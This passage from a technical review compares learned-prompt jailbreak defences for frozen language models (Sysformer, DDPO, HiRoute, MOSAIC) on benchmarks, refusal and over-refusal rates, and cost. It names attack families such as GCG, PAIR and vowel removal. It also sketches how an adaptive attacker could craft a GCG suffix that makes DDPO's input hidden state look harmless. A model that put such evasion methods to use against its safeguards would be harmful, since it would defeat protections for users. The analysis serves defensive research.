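The box in such a plot normally covers only the middle half of the results, so a few attacks can be very successful even when the box is high. This matters because an attacker who can try all 16 attacks needs only one that works. If the lower edge of the box were at 90%, for example, about 12 of the attacks would have a refusal rate of 90% or more, but the model might never refuse the other four, and its average refusal rate could be as low as 67.5%.

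On the other hand, some responses that do not count as refusals may be useless to an attacker. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so a confused reply to a request with its vowels removed would count against Sysformer.

Sharma and colleagues found no notable difference between the attacks they had trained on and the rest. This is encouraging, but several of the untrained attacks closely resemble the trained ones. The appendix names 14 attacks (some may have had more than one setting), eight of which were not used in training. Three of these eight are other forms of PAP and one is another form of GCG. The other four are more distinct. They remove the vowels, have the model encode the question before answering it, split sensitive words into syllables, or tell the model to begin with an affirmative sentence.

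Training applied the attack templates only to harmful prompts, so Sysformer could have learned to treat the attack's style as a sign of harm. It could then refuse a harmless request that slightly resembles style injection, such as one for a bedtime story without the word "the". The low over-refusal rates don't rule this out because they were measured on plain harmless prompts. Wrapping harmless prompts in the same templates would test it.

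### Settings and text quality

Zephyr, Phi and Mistral were very sensitive to the loss weights, while Llama-3.1 was largely stable. Raising the compliance weight did not reliably reduce refusals of harmless test prompts and sometimes made results worse. Sharma and colleagues generally recommend a moderate compliance weight, between 0.2 and 0.5, or extra instruction data. Their own best configurations only partly follow this advice. Three of the ten used a compliance weight of 1, and both of Mistral's used no compliance loss and relied on Alpaca instead. A deployer will therefore probably need to repeat the search for good weights for each model, with enough labelled prompts to tell the settings apart.

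The refusal rates are weak evidence of answer quality. Sysformer's training rewards "Sure here is" followed by the user's request, and the refusal judge accepts any attempt at an answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score on harmless prompts by repeating the question and continuing with nonsense.

Llama-3.1's published answers are coherent but show some influence from the template. All three answers to harmless prompts begin "Sure, here is" and repeat most of the request. One prompt that JailbreakBench counts as harmless asks for an impassioned article about "ethnic genocide and cultural normalization". The answer condemns both as heinous crimes, which makes little sense for cultural normalization. A few truncated answers are not enough to judge whether quality has suffered, though Sharma and colleagues call the examples reasonable.

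The refusals also begin with the trained sentence, but the frozen model can add to it. When asked for help with a school shooting, Llama-3.1 refused and then gave the number of a suicide prevention line for anyone thinking of harming themselves or others, although the fixed refusal target did not mention a helpline.

Training on such a short refusal may also leave a weakness, because the refusal loss covers only a handful of tokens at the start of the answer. If an attack gets the model past those tokens, for instance by making it start with an agreeable phrase, the rest of the answer is text that this loss never trained directly. Sharma and colleagues cite other research in which extending safety training deeper into the response helped considerably, and suggest trying the same with Sysformer.

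### Cost and limits

Running all the JailbreakBench tests, including the jailbreaks, took between 2.0 and 2.7 times as long with Sysformer as with the default prompt. On Llama-3.1, the time rose from 835 to 2,195 seconds. The fixed soft prompt adds no module and leaves the number of tokens unchanged, yet it took about as long as Sysformer. Most of the delay therefore probably comes from how the experimental code handles embeddings, and better engineering might remove much of it. Sharma and colleagues did not try to optimise the running time.

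Memory is a bigger obstacle during training. The paper says Sysformer needs at most 50 GB more than the fixed soft prompt, but its figures show increases of 61 GiB on Zephyr, 83 GiB on Mistral and 96 GiB on Llama-3.1. Different settings may explain part of this, since Llama-2 used slightly less memory with Sysformer. Memory also limited the tests to fairly small models, so whether Sysformer works on large ones is unknown.

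A provider can process a fixed system prompt once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every request. Sysformer changes the prompt each time, so the frozen model has to process all of it again. In their analysis of running time, Sharma and colleagues argue that the method is promising for models with very long system prompts, but in their conclusion they accept that the extra computation could be prohibitive once such caching is taken into account. It is trivial for a two-sentence prompt but could matter a good deal for one of several thousand words.

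Each Sysformer also works with only one frozen model, because it reads and writes that model's embeddings. A deployer who switches models has to train a new Sysformer, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether a universal version is possible. They do see an advantage in using vectors instead of text, because attackers can use a leaked written prompt to plan a jailbreak, and a trained module is arguably harder to leak.

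## Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization: one computed vector inside the model

Sysformer works on raw embeddings, before the frozen model has processed any of the request. Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), which Obidov and colleagues published in March 2026, acts after the request has passed through more than half of the model's layers. By then the hidden states reflect what the words mean together. A small network uses one of these states to compute a single vector, which the remaining layers process along with the request.

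Obidov and colleagues also considered having a second language model generate a prefix for each request, but then both models would have to process every request. A large second model would be slow, and a small one might misinterpret the subtle requests that most need a tailored prompt. DDPO avoids these problems by using hidden states that the frozen model computes anyway.

### How DDPO computes and inserts the vector

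The deployer first chooses a layer, once for each model. This involves running a set of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and recording the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer. The last token is a good choice because attention lets it draw on all the tokens before it. Each layer *l* then gets a score:

score(*l*) = average of cos(*u*, *v*) over all pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt

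where *u* and *v* are the two prompts' hidden states at that layer. The cosine similarity, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. DDPO uses the layer N with the lowest score. In all five models tested, the score was high in the early layers, reached its minimum between 62% and 81% of the way through, and then rose again. In a model with 32 layers, that puts N at roughly 20 to 26.

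The score is only a rough guide because it ignores how much prompts of the same kind differ from one another. If harmful and harmless prompts were both scattered in every direction, the average similarity would be near zero even though the two groups were not separated. Obidov and colleagues do not report trying DDPO at other layers, so we don't know how much the choice of layer matters.

Once the layer is fixed, DDPO handles each request in five steps:

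1. The software adds a placeholder after the request, a vector of zeros that attention ignores, and runs the first N layers.
2. It takes the hidden state *h* of the request's last real token at layer N.
3. A two-layer network computes the vector *e* = W₂ · GELU(W₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂. The Ws and *b*s are trained numbers, and GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero.
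4. The vector *e* replaces the placeholder, and attention stops ignoring that position.
5. The remaining layers process the extended sequence, and the model generates its answer, reusing the same *e* for every token.

The computation pauses at layer N and continues from there, so the first N layers run only once. The placeholder reserves a position from the start, so inserting the vector doesn't change the position numbering.

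The network has 512 units in its middle layer. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the network has about 4.2 million trained parameters, less than 0.1% as many as a 7-billion-parameter model.

Reading the request this late should also avoid Sysformer's apparent problem with word order, because the hidden state depends on the order of the words.

Training changes only the small network. The loss is

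λ₁ × refusal loss on harmful prompts + λ₂ × loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts

where each loss is the negative log probability of the target answer with *e* in place. For harmful prompts, the target is a set refusal such as "I cannot fulfill this request." The two λs set the balance between refusing and helping, but Obidov and colleagues do not report their values.

Training should take less time and memory than for Sysformer, because the gradient only has to pass back from the output to layer N rather than through the whole frozen model. In *Late Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested a very similar design on text classification. It trained twice as fast as full fine-tuning and used 56.6% less memory. Obidov and colleagues describe DDPO's overhead as minimal, which is plausible, but they give no timings.

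### Is this still prompting?

Liu and colleagues thought of their method, Late Prompt Tuning, as prompting. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, passes it through a small network and inserts the resulting vectors at the same layer. *Late Prompt Tuning* anticipates most of DDPO's mechanism, although the DDPO paper does not cite it. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that "deep prompt tuning" already existed, and claim only to be the first to use it against jailbreaks. They also claim that DDPO is the first prompt-optimisation defence to generate its vectors for each input, but that was arguably Sysformer, released in June 2025.

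*Improving Prompt Tuning with Learned Prompting Layers* (2023) likewise counts soft prompts inserted among the hidden states as prompt tuning. DDPO is prompt tuning in this sense because it adds a position to the sequence and doesn't change the model's weights. Each position can only use information from earlier ones, so a vector placed after the request doesn't alter the hidden states of the user's words.

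The vector is never part of the model's input, and it seems to do more than a normal prompt. In Obidov and colleagues' notation, it comes last in the sequence, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. If the code follows the notation, that prediction starts from the small network's output, which could push the model directly towards "I cannot" or a helpful opening.

This makes DDPO closely related to activation steering, which changes hidden states directly. *AdaSteer* (2025), for example, adds a refusal-promoting vector at each token position, with a strength that depends on the request. DDPO differs slightly in that it adds a new position instead of modifying the existing ones.

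To use DDPO, a deployer must be able to read and change the model's internal activations while the model runs. Even an API that accepted embeddings instead of text would not be enough.

### Results on five models

The training set included 50 examples of harmful prompts disguised with GCG or handwritten jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues then ran the same tests as for PAT, RPO and DRO, with 2,070 attacks on each model (230 of each of the nine types) and 500 difficult harmless prompts. They also trained a fixed vector for comparison. Each cell below shows the average attack success rate, followed by the share of difficult harmless prompts that the model answered.

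| Model | No defence | Fixed vector | Computed vector (DDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.77% / 94.45% | 12.32% / 98.60% | 0.77% / 97.80% |
| Deepseek 7B | 59.52% / 91.45% | 22.90% / 86.80% | 0.39% / 94.60% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.39% / 90.91% | 47.20% / 96.00% | 0.68% / 95.80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.63% / 69.36% | 9.52% / 70.00% | 1.40% / 93.20% |
| Openchat 3.5 | 71.20% / 96.45% | 79.32% / 99.00% | 0.97% / 95.60% |

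With DDPO, between 8 and 29 of the 2,070 attacks succeeded on each model. Llama 2, which had refused many of the difficult harmless prompts, answered far more of them. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly. The largest drop was from 65.46% to 63.53%, on Llama 3, while PAT, RPO and DRO each lowered every model's score by at least three points.

Zheng and colleagues found that a model's hidden states already largely separate harmful from harmless questions. The network may therefore mainly have to learn how to act on that difference, which could explain why so few jailbreak examples were enough to train its millions of parameters.

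Seven of the nine attack types were absent from training, but the test was easier than that suggests because five of the seven (PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA and GCG-M) are relatives of GCG that also use gradients to find strings of tokens. PAIR, which rewords the request, is a better test of whether the defence generalises. DDPO cut PAIR's success rate from 97.05% to 4.35% on Openchat and from 73.42% to 3.48% on Vicuna.

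Plain harmful requests were the other type absent from training. A network trained on jailbreaks might learn to react to strange suffixes and role-play instead of to harm, and plain requests contain neither. DDPO still reduced their success rate on Openchat from 62.94% to 1.30%. On Llama 3, it did slightly worse than PAT, RPO and DRO, with six of 230 plain requests succeeding compared with none for the other three.

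Obidov and colleagues do not say who or what judged the answers. This probably matters little for the low attack success rates, since almost any judge would recognise a stock refusal. It matters more for the harmless prompts, where the judge had to decide whether an answer was correct and helpful.

The paper also doesn't report how many harmless prompts were used in training or where they came from. The harmless test prompts came from JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. If the training prompts came from the same sources, the network may have learned some of their typical phrasing, and it could do worse on users' harmless requests than on the test prompts.

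### Does it matter that the vector is computed?

The fixed vector in the table is the most direct test in this literature of whether adapting a safety prompt to the request makes a difference. Obidov and colleagues inserted it at the same layer as DDPO's computed vector and trained it on the same data, but kept it the same for every request. On Openchat, 79.32% of attacks succeeded with the fixed vector and 0.97% with the computed one, a difference that sampling error could not plausibly explain.

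But the fixed vector was a weak baseline. On three of the five models (Llama 3, Vicuna and Openchat), attacks succeeded more often with it than with no defence. The exact differences are unreliable because the undefended models probably answered a different set of prompts, but the fixed vector clearly did not work as intended.

On those same three models, the fixed vector also raised the share of harmless prompts answered, which suggests that it made them more compliant in general. This may be due to the balance between the two losses, which is set by λ₁ and λ₂. A computed vector can encourage refusal for one request and helpfulness for another, but a fixed vector is the same for every request, so the balance should affect it more. Obidov and colleagues do not mention tuning the balance separately for the fixed vector. Giving refusals more weight might have made the models safer, but also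 more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

The fixed vector also has only about a thousandth as many trained numbers as DDPO's network (4,096 on most of these models). Obidov and colleagues tried inserting 5 and 10 computed vectors instead of one and found no consistent benefit, but they did not report trying several fixed vectors. DRO, which trains a fixed vector for every token of a written safety prompt, had a lower attack success rate than the single fixed vector on every model except Deepseek.

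The choice of layer may have put the fixed vector at a further disadvantage. DDPO's rule picks the layer where the hidden states contain the most information about harm, but a fixed vector doesn't use that information. In a 32-layer model, a fixed vector inserted at layer 20 to 26 has only 6 to 12 layers left to interact with the request. Liu and colleagues found that fixed soft prompts worked best around the middle of a 24-layer model, at layers 12 to 14, and got worse when inserted later, which they attribute to weaker interaction between the prompt and the text. Their model was much smaller and the tasks were simple classification, so the best layer for a chat model could well be different.

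Liu and colleagues also compared fixed and computed vectors, but their fixed version was a reasonable method in its own right. It averaged 87.9 over ten classification tasks, while three versions with computed vectors averaged between 90.1 and 90.6, a gain of less than three points. Defending against jailbreaks may benefit more from adaptation than classification does, and part of DDPO's large lead probably comes from the weakness of the method it was compared with.

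Other evidence suggests that a fixed soft prompt can do much better than this one. On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues raised the safety rate from 54.0% to 91.5% with a single shared soft prompt, while a mixture of prompts weighted for each request reached only 71.0%. They used different harmful requests and a different training method, so their result does not contradict DDPO's.

The Deepseek result is the best evidence for adaptation, even though Openchat's is more dramatic. On Deepseek, the fixed vector cut attack success from 59.52% to 22.90%, but the model answered fewer harmless prompts. The computed vector did better on both measures. Rebalancing the losses probably could not close this gap, because it would normally improve one of the fixed vector's scores and worsen the other. A stronger fixed prompt, with more vectors and a layer chosen to suit it, might close some of the gap.

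Even a completely fair comparison would leave open, as with Sysformer, whether two ready-made prompts would do just as well.

### Attacks on the defended model

Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and can optimise prompts against it, but they never state that they optimised any attacks with DDPO in place. They describe the test prompts as "unseen samples" of each attack type, which may mean that they prepared the attacks beforehand against an undefended model. It is therefore safer to read the low success rates as results against attackers who did not know about the defence.

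An attacker who did know about DDPO's network would have an obvious target in its only input, the hidden state of the last token. Whoever writes the request has a lot of control over that token and the ones just before it. GCG could search for a suffix that makes this state resemble a harmless request's, so that the network computes a vector that encourages an answer. The search could still use gradients, because they pass through the network as easily as through the rest of the model.

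This kind of attack has had some success against a related defence. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a trained module that changes the model's hidden states when they resemble those of a jailbreak. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, attack success rose from 7.10 to 12.55 when GCG was run against the defended model, and to 15.54 when the attack also accounted for the steering. The defence still held up fairly well, but the success rate more than doubled. DDPO could be more or less fragile than this.

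No other group appears to have published a replication of DDPO, and Chen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Obidov and colleagues have released their code, so independent testing could start with an adaptive GCG attack on one of their defended models.

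## HiRoute: mixing safety prompts by type of risk

Sysformer and DDPO are both trained to make the frozen model answer a harmful request with a short stock refusal. Such a refusal doesn't help someone who had a legitimate reason for asking or who worded an innocent question badly. HiRoute, which Chen and colleagues released in August 2026, aims for answers that decline the harmful part, explain the risk and offer a lawful alternative. It keeps one soft prompt for each of four types of risk, and a router mixes them to suit the request.

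OpenAI had already moved in this direction with its own models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same details of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic compound. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded each answer with a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. A refusal could also count as helpful if it was well explained and offered a good alternative. This training changes the model's weights, whereas Chen and colleagues try to get similar answers from a frozen model.

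### The gate and the mix

The router takes the frozen model's last-layer hidden states for the request. A small attention network processes them and averages the result into one list of numbers. The router uses this list to compute *p*(safe), the probability that the request is safe, and four risk scores between 0 and 1, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. The scores are independent, so a request for help stealing a customer's bank details and emptying the account can score high on several at once.

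If *p*(safe) is above 0.95, the frozen model answers with no safety prompt at all. A question about killing a Python process would ideally go this way. For every other request, HiRoute inserts 20 vectors between the user's text and the start of the answer:

P_mix ⊕ P_shared

The shared prompt has 15 vectors and is the same for every request that the gate holds back. The mix has five, which HiRoute computes from four risk-specific prompts P₁ to P₄ of five vectors each:

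P_mix = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + α₃P₃ + α₄P₄, where αₖ = *p*ₖ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄)

and *p*ₖ is the score for risk *k*.

Both parts of the design have precedents. *ATTEMPT* (2022) mixed soft prompts for each input on general language tasks, and *The Safety Reminder* (2025) used a classifier on hidden states to decide when to insert a safety soft prompt into models that take images and text.

Suppose the bank-details request scores 0.9 for cybercrime, 0.6 for economic crime, 0.3 for privacy and 0.2 for violence. Dividing each score by their total, 2.0, gives weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The first vector of the mix is then the sum of 45% of the first cybercrime vector, 30% of the first economic-crime vector, 15% of the first privacy vector and 10% of the first violence vector. The other vectors are mixed the same way.

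Suppose someone asks how to make an illegal drug, which belongs to none of the four categories. The gate holds the request back, but the risk scores might be only 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Dividing each score by their sum, 0.04, gives weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The frozen model still gets a full-strength mix, half of it from the cybercrime prompt, even though the cybercrime score was only 0.02. This is an inference from the formula. Chen and colleagues did not test it, but they acknowledge that unfamiliar combinations of risk may get poor weights. The same thing would happen to a harmless maths problem that just missed the gate's threshold. Requests outside the four categories are probably common in the tests too, since JailbreakBench alone has ten categories of harm.

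### Training on pairs of answers

Chen and colleagues first train the router, with the model frozen. They train its safe-or-risky output on WildGuardMix, a collection of requests labelled harmful or unharmful, and its four risk scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has labels for types of harm. Using separate datasets should stop the safe-or-risky output from classifying only those four types of harm as risky.

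They then freeze the router as well and train the soft prompts with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred answer is safe and helpful, and the rejected one is unsafe or of low quality. Let

Δ = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

and write Δₚ for its value with the soft prompts in place and Δ₀ for its value without them. The loss is

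−log σ(0.1 × (Δₚ − Δ₀))

Like DRO's refusal loss, this loss is 0.69 when the prompts make no difference, and it falls as they increase the preferred answer's lead over the other answer. The preferred answer can be several paragraphs of advice, so the training can teach much more than a fixed opening such as "I cannot help you with that". But the quality of the answer pairs limits what it can teach. There were 1,200 pairs for the shared prompt and 1,000 for the risk-specific ones.

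Training alternates between the two levels. While one changes, the other stays fixed but remains in the input, so each is trained to work with the other. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the risk-specific prompts by themselves and added the shared prompt afterwards, Mistral-7B's safety rate on harmful requests was 74.8%, compared with 93.2% for joint training.

### Why HiRoute needs both levels

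GPT-5.4 rated the helpfulness of each safe answer from 1 to 10. A bare refusal gets 1 or 2, a refusal with reasons and general suggestions gets 5 or 6, and a refusal with concrete alternatives gets 7 or 8. Chen and colleagues tried each level separately on two models. Each cell gives the safety rate and the average helpfulness.

| Model | Shared prompt alone | Routed mix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 91.5% / 5.3 | 71.0% / 7.4 |
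| Zephyr-7B | 93.0% / 6.1 | 72.5% / 7.2 |

In the sample answers to a request for cyberattack instructions, the undefended model disclaimed any support for attacks and then described the stages of one. With the shared prompt, it refused in two sentences. With full HiRoute, it declined and explained how to guard against phishing, malware and password theft.

One way to combine the two numbers is to count every unsafe answer as having zero helpfulness, which is similar to OpenAI's reward. On Mistral, the shared prompt then scores 0.915 × 5.3 = 4.8 and the mix scores 0.71 × 7.4 = 5.3. The mix scores higher even though it produces more than three times as many unsafe answers, so few deployers would want to choose between them by this score alone.

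With both levels in place, Mistral reached 93.2% safety and kept a helpfulness of 7.4. A further test shows how much of this depends on the routing:

| Setup on Mistral-7B | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-specific prompts, equal weights | 65.2% | 7.1 |
| Risk-specific prompts, routed weights | 69.8% | 7.4 |
| Routed weights and shared prompt | 93.2% | 7.4 |

(The second row looks like the same setup that scored 71.0% in the earlier comparison. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

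Matching the weights to the request raised safety by 4.6 points, and adding a prompt shared by all risky requests raised it by another 23.4. In AdaShield's results, too, better prompts contributed more than matching them to the request. The table also lacks the most informative row, which would combine the shared prompt with an equal-weight mix. If that combination did as well as full HiRoute, a deployer could drop the four risk scores and keep only the gate.

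The balance between the levels is adjustable. With 19 shared vectors and a one-vector mix, safety was 93.7% but helpfulness fell to 6.7. With 11 shared vectors and a nine-vector mix, safety was 85.5% and helpfulness was 7.5. Safety was more sensitive to the total number of vectors, dropping by about ten points when Chen and colleagues either halved it from 20 or increased it to 30. They used a single random seed throughout, so some of the advantage of using 20 may be luck.

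### What the gate contributes

The main results below also include a larger model, Vicuna-13B. Each cell gives the figure without HiRoute, then with it. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness of safe answers | Over-refusal on XSTest | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% → 93.2% | 7.3 → 7.4 | 1.2% → 2.5% | 51.0% → 48.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.8% → 97.7% | 5.7 → 6.1 | 1.3% → 3.0% | 11.3% → 9.2% |
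| Zephyr-7B | 40.2% → 94.8% | 6.5 → 6.8 | 3.0% → 7.0% | 22.0% → 20.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% → 97.7% | 5.6 → 5.9 | 1.7% → 2.0% | 10.0% → 10.5% |

The gains on Mistral and Zephyr are very large. The only evidence on a bigger model comes from Vicuna-13B, which was already safe 92.2% of the time and so had little room for improvement.

HiRoute's advantage over fixed prompts is mostly in over-refusal. On Mistral, RPO came within two points of HiRoute's safety rate but made the model refuse far more harmless questions. However, RPO and DRO were tested without a gate, and any safety prompt will cause less over-refusal if a classifier withholds it from requests that look safe. Chen and colleagues tested neither a fixed prompt behind their gate nor HiRoute without it, so the low over-refusal could be due to the gate, the preference training or both. It is therefore weak evidence for mixing prompts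 by type of risk.

The threshold sets how cautious the gate is. These are the results on Mistral:

| Threshold for *p*(safe) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on JailbreakBench | 82.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Correct on GSM8K | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 48.0% |

Requests that pass the gate go to the unmodified model, so any loss in maths accuracy beyond random variation between runs must come from problems the gate held back. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 raises safety by 13 points and lowers maths accuracy by 2.5 points, a trade-off most deployers would accept. They would also want to know how over-refusal changes with the threshold, but Chen and colleagues report it only at 0.95.

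They say they chose the threshold on validation data separate from the test sets. Yet both figures at a threshold of 0.95 are identical to the final test results, and so are the default rows in their comparisons of prompt length. They may have chosen these settings on the test benchmarks, which would slightly inflate HiRoute's results. That could easily explain a lead of one or two points over RPO, but not a 40-point gain on Mistral.

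The routers for the three 7-billion-parameter models correctly labelled 84% to 90% of held-out requests as safe or risky, and caught 80% to 89% of the harmful ones. All the catch rates correspond to whole numbers out of 76, so the test probably contained only 76 harmful requests. Mistral's router apparently caught 65 of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 76% to 92%. These rates presumably come from giving each request its more probable label. Requiring 95% confidence that a request is safe before letting it through should catch more harmful requests, but also hold back more harmless ones. Any harmful request the router still misses reaches the frozen model without a safety prompt, as with AdaShield.

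Telling the four risks apart was harder, particularly for Mistral's router. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 68%, compared with 80% for Vicuna-7B's.

Chen and colleagues also ran GCG against each undefended 7-billion-parameter model and added the resulting suffixes to the requests sent to HiRoute. Average safety under attack was 34.6% without HiRoute and 88.3% with it. The largest improvement was on Zephyr, from 19.7% to 88.0%. They point out that the attacker did not optimise the suffixes against the router or the trained prompts.

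### The risk in a more useful answer

A refusal that goes on to explain and suggest alternatives might include something dangerous, unlike a bare refusal. One of HiRoute's sample answers comes close to doing so. The user asked for a tutorial on insider trading without getting caught. HiRoute's answer begins with the legal penalties, but then says that "to avoid getting caught", one should follow strict compliance measures. It also recommends keeping records that help to show a trade was not based on inside information. Perhaps a dishonest trader could use this advice as well as an honest one.

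*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk directly. Instead of prompts, it uses activation steering, adding one vector that promotes refusal and another that promotes explanations and alternatives. The refusal vector is strongest at the start of the answer and fades as the other grows. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Since the steered model offered alternatives about three times as often, the share of all answers that contained an unsafe one rose from about 2% to about 13%.

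With only the vector for alternatives, 24.9% of the alternatives were unsafe. The refusal vector therefore seems to serve a similar purpose to HiRoute's shared prompt, restraining the model while the other component makes the answer more useful. Chen and colleagues did not find the same increase in harm, since HiRoute improved both safety and helpfulness. But they did not separately count harmful details in the alternatives, and a judge that labels whole answers might miss some.

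Kwon and colleagues also show how much damage a bad gate can do. CAST, an earlier steering method, wrongly classed many maths questions as risky, which cut Llama's GSM8K score from 74.6% to 0.4%. Kwon and colleagues therefore set their own gate to avoid false alarms. Of the requests that triggered it, 95.9% were harmful, but it missed almost a quarter of all harmful requests. The gate measures how far the model is already inclined to refuse, so it probably misses the harmful requests that the model is most willing to answer. On Llama, the refusal rate did not rise on any of the four harmful test sets. HiRoute's gate errs towards false alarms instead, which is acceptable because its prompts do far less damage to ordinary answers.

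### MOSAIC: letting the deployer choose the risks

HiRoute infers the relevant risks from the request, but sometimes the deployer already knows them. A homework service for children might need to rule out gambling and alcohol, which a general assistant can discuss freely. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small soft prompt for each such category, and the deployer or the surrounding software switches on the ones that apply. The user's wording doesn't affect that choice, so a cleverly phrased request cannot switch a prompt off. The frozen model still has to recognise that the request falls under the prompt's category.

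MOSAIC places the active prompts end to end in front of the request, so each active category makes the input longer, whereas HiRoute's mix always has five vectors. However, MOSAIC keeps every active category's vectors at full strength. In HiRoute, a risk with a weight of 0.10 contributes its prompt at only a tenth of full strength.

Prompts that work individually may fail when combined. When Peng and colleagues trained each prompt separately, the model refused only about half of the prohibited requests with two categories active and about a third with three, which is roughly what would happen if only one prompt took effect. They therefore trained the prompts on combinations of categories. Five categories allow 31 combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each new category, so they fixed the amount of training data for each size of combination and divided it among the combinations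 of that size.

For a prohibited request, the training target is a fixed refusal. For a permitted one, the loss includes

KL(p_without ‖ p_with)

which measures how far the model's token probabilities with the prompts in place have moved from its probabilities without them. It is zero if the two are identical. The frozen model thus supplies its own example of how it should answer when no active rule applies.

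Peng and colleagues tested five categories (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) using requests that mainstream models normally answer. With a written instruction listing the prohibited topics, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.7% of prohibited requests when one category was active, but only 44.5% when four were. With MOSAIC, using five vectors per category, it refused 99.8% and 100%. It also refused fewer permitted requests with MOSAIC, 4.3% with one category and 1.8% with four, compared with 10.2% and 13.9% with the written instruction. After training on two categories, Peng and colleagues added a third without changing the existing prompts, and the refusal rate on prohibited requests fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.4%.

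They suggest that training on larger combinations sharpened the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and so reduced over-refusal. But the test may have become easier instead, because with more categories active, fewer of the permitted requests concern a sensitive topic. The training and test requests also came from the same process, and the general requests were unrelated to the five topics. Someone asking how to help a brother stop gambling would be a harder case for a service that has switched on the betting prompt. If the service refused, the fixed refusal MOSAIC learned would offer that person no alternative.

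## Comparison with fine-tuning and guard classifiers

A deployer with enough access to run Sysformer, DDPO or HiRoute could also fine-tune the model or put a guard classifier in front of it. Both alternatives are older and better understood, so a prompt module is worth using only if it does something they do worse or not at all.

### Sysformer against LoRA

Sharma and colleagues compared Sysformer, which computes a new system prompt for each request, with LoRA fine-tuning on the same five models. The table gives the refusal gaps in percentage points.

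| Model | JailbreakBench, LoRA | JailbreakBench, Sysformer | StrongREJECT, LoRA | StrongREJECT, Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 73.3 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.3 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Sysformer beats LoRA in five of the ten comparisons, ties in one and trails in four, so Sharma and colleagues' claim that it "either matches or outperforms" LoRA is too strong.

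Three of the nine differences between Sysformer and LoRA are a single prompt out of 30. Sysformer's best result is on Phi, which refused 27 of 30 harmful JailbreakBench prompts with Sysformer and 18 with LoRA. LoRA's best results are on StrongREJECT, where Llama-2 refused all 94 harmful prompts with LoRA and 76 with Sysformer, and Zephyr refused 87 with LoRA and 71 with Sysformer.

The training data may explain part of Sysformer's shortfall on StrongREJECT, where harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones by about three to one. When Sharma and colleagues trained Sysformer on JailbreakBench, which has an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on StrongREJECT, Zephyr refused 91 of the 94 harmful prompts, and its gap rose to 76.8 points, above LoRA's. Llama-2 refused 92, but it also refused seven of the 30 harmless prompts instead of one, so its gap fell slightly. They did not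 try the same switch with LoRA. The appendix also lists the best settings for Sysformer and the fixed soft prompt but not for LoRA, so it is unclear whether LoRA's settings were searched as thoroughly.

### The cost of training each

Sharma and colleagues present Sysformer as an alternative to "costly fine-tuning", but it probably has more trained parameters than the LoRA they compared it with. They give no count, so the following is an estimate from the published design. Sysformer has two self-attention and two cross-attention blocks. A standard attention block contains four square matrices, and on a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, that makes

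4 blocks × 4 matrices × 4,096² ≈ 268 million

LoRA adds *r* × (*m* + *n*) trained numbers to a matrix with *m* inputs and *n* outputs, where *r* is the rank, here 16. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has four 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices and three larger matrices that connect 4,096 numbers with 11,008. If LoRA covers all seven, the total is

32 × 16 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 40 million

On these assumptions, Sysformer trains nearly seven times as many numbers. Any feed-forward layers in its code would add more.

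Sysformer is unlikely to need fewer resources to train than LoRA, since both methods need gradients through the whole model. The paper's memory figures don't include LoRA.

Keeping the original weights intact might better preserve the model's general abilities. Sharma and colleagues checked this for Sysformer on two models with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. On ordinary instructions, Llama-2's score fell from 0.849 to 0.841 and Llama-3.1's rose from 0.833 to 0.847. The changes are small, but without LoRA's scores they don't show that Sysformer preserves general abilities better than LoRA.

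Once training is over, LoRA is faster than Sysformer, because a deployer can merge LoRA's matrices into the weights and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. Sharma and colleagues also timed Sysformer with the prompt computed once and reused for every token of the answer, and found that it added 22 to 27 seconds on JailbreakBench.

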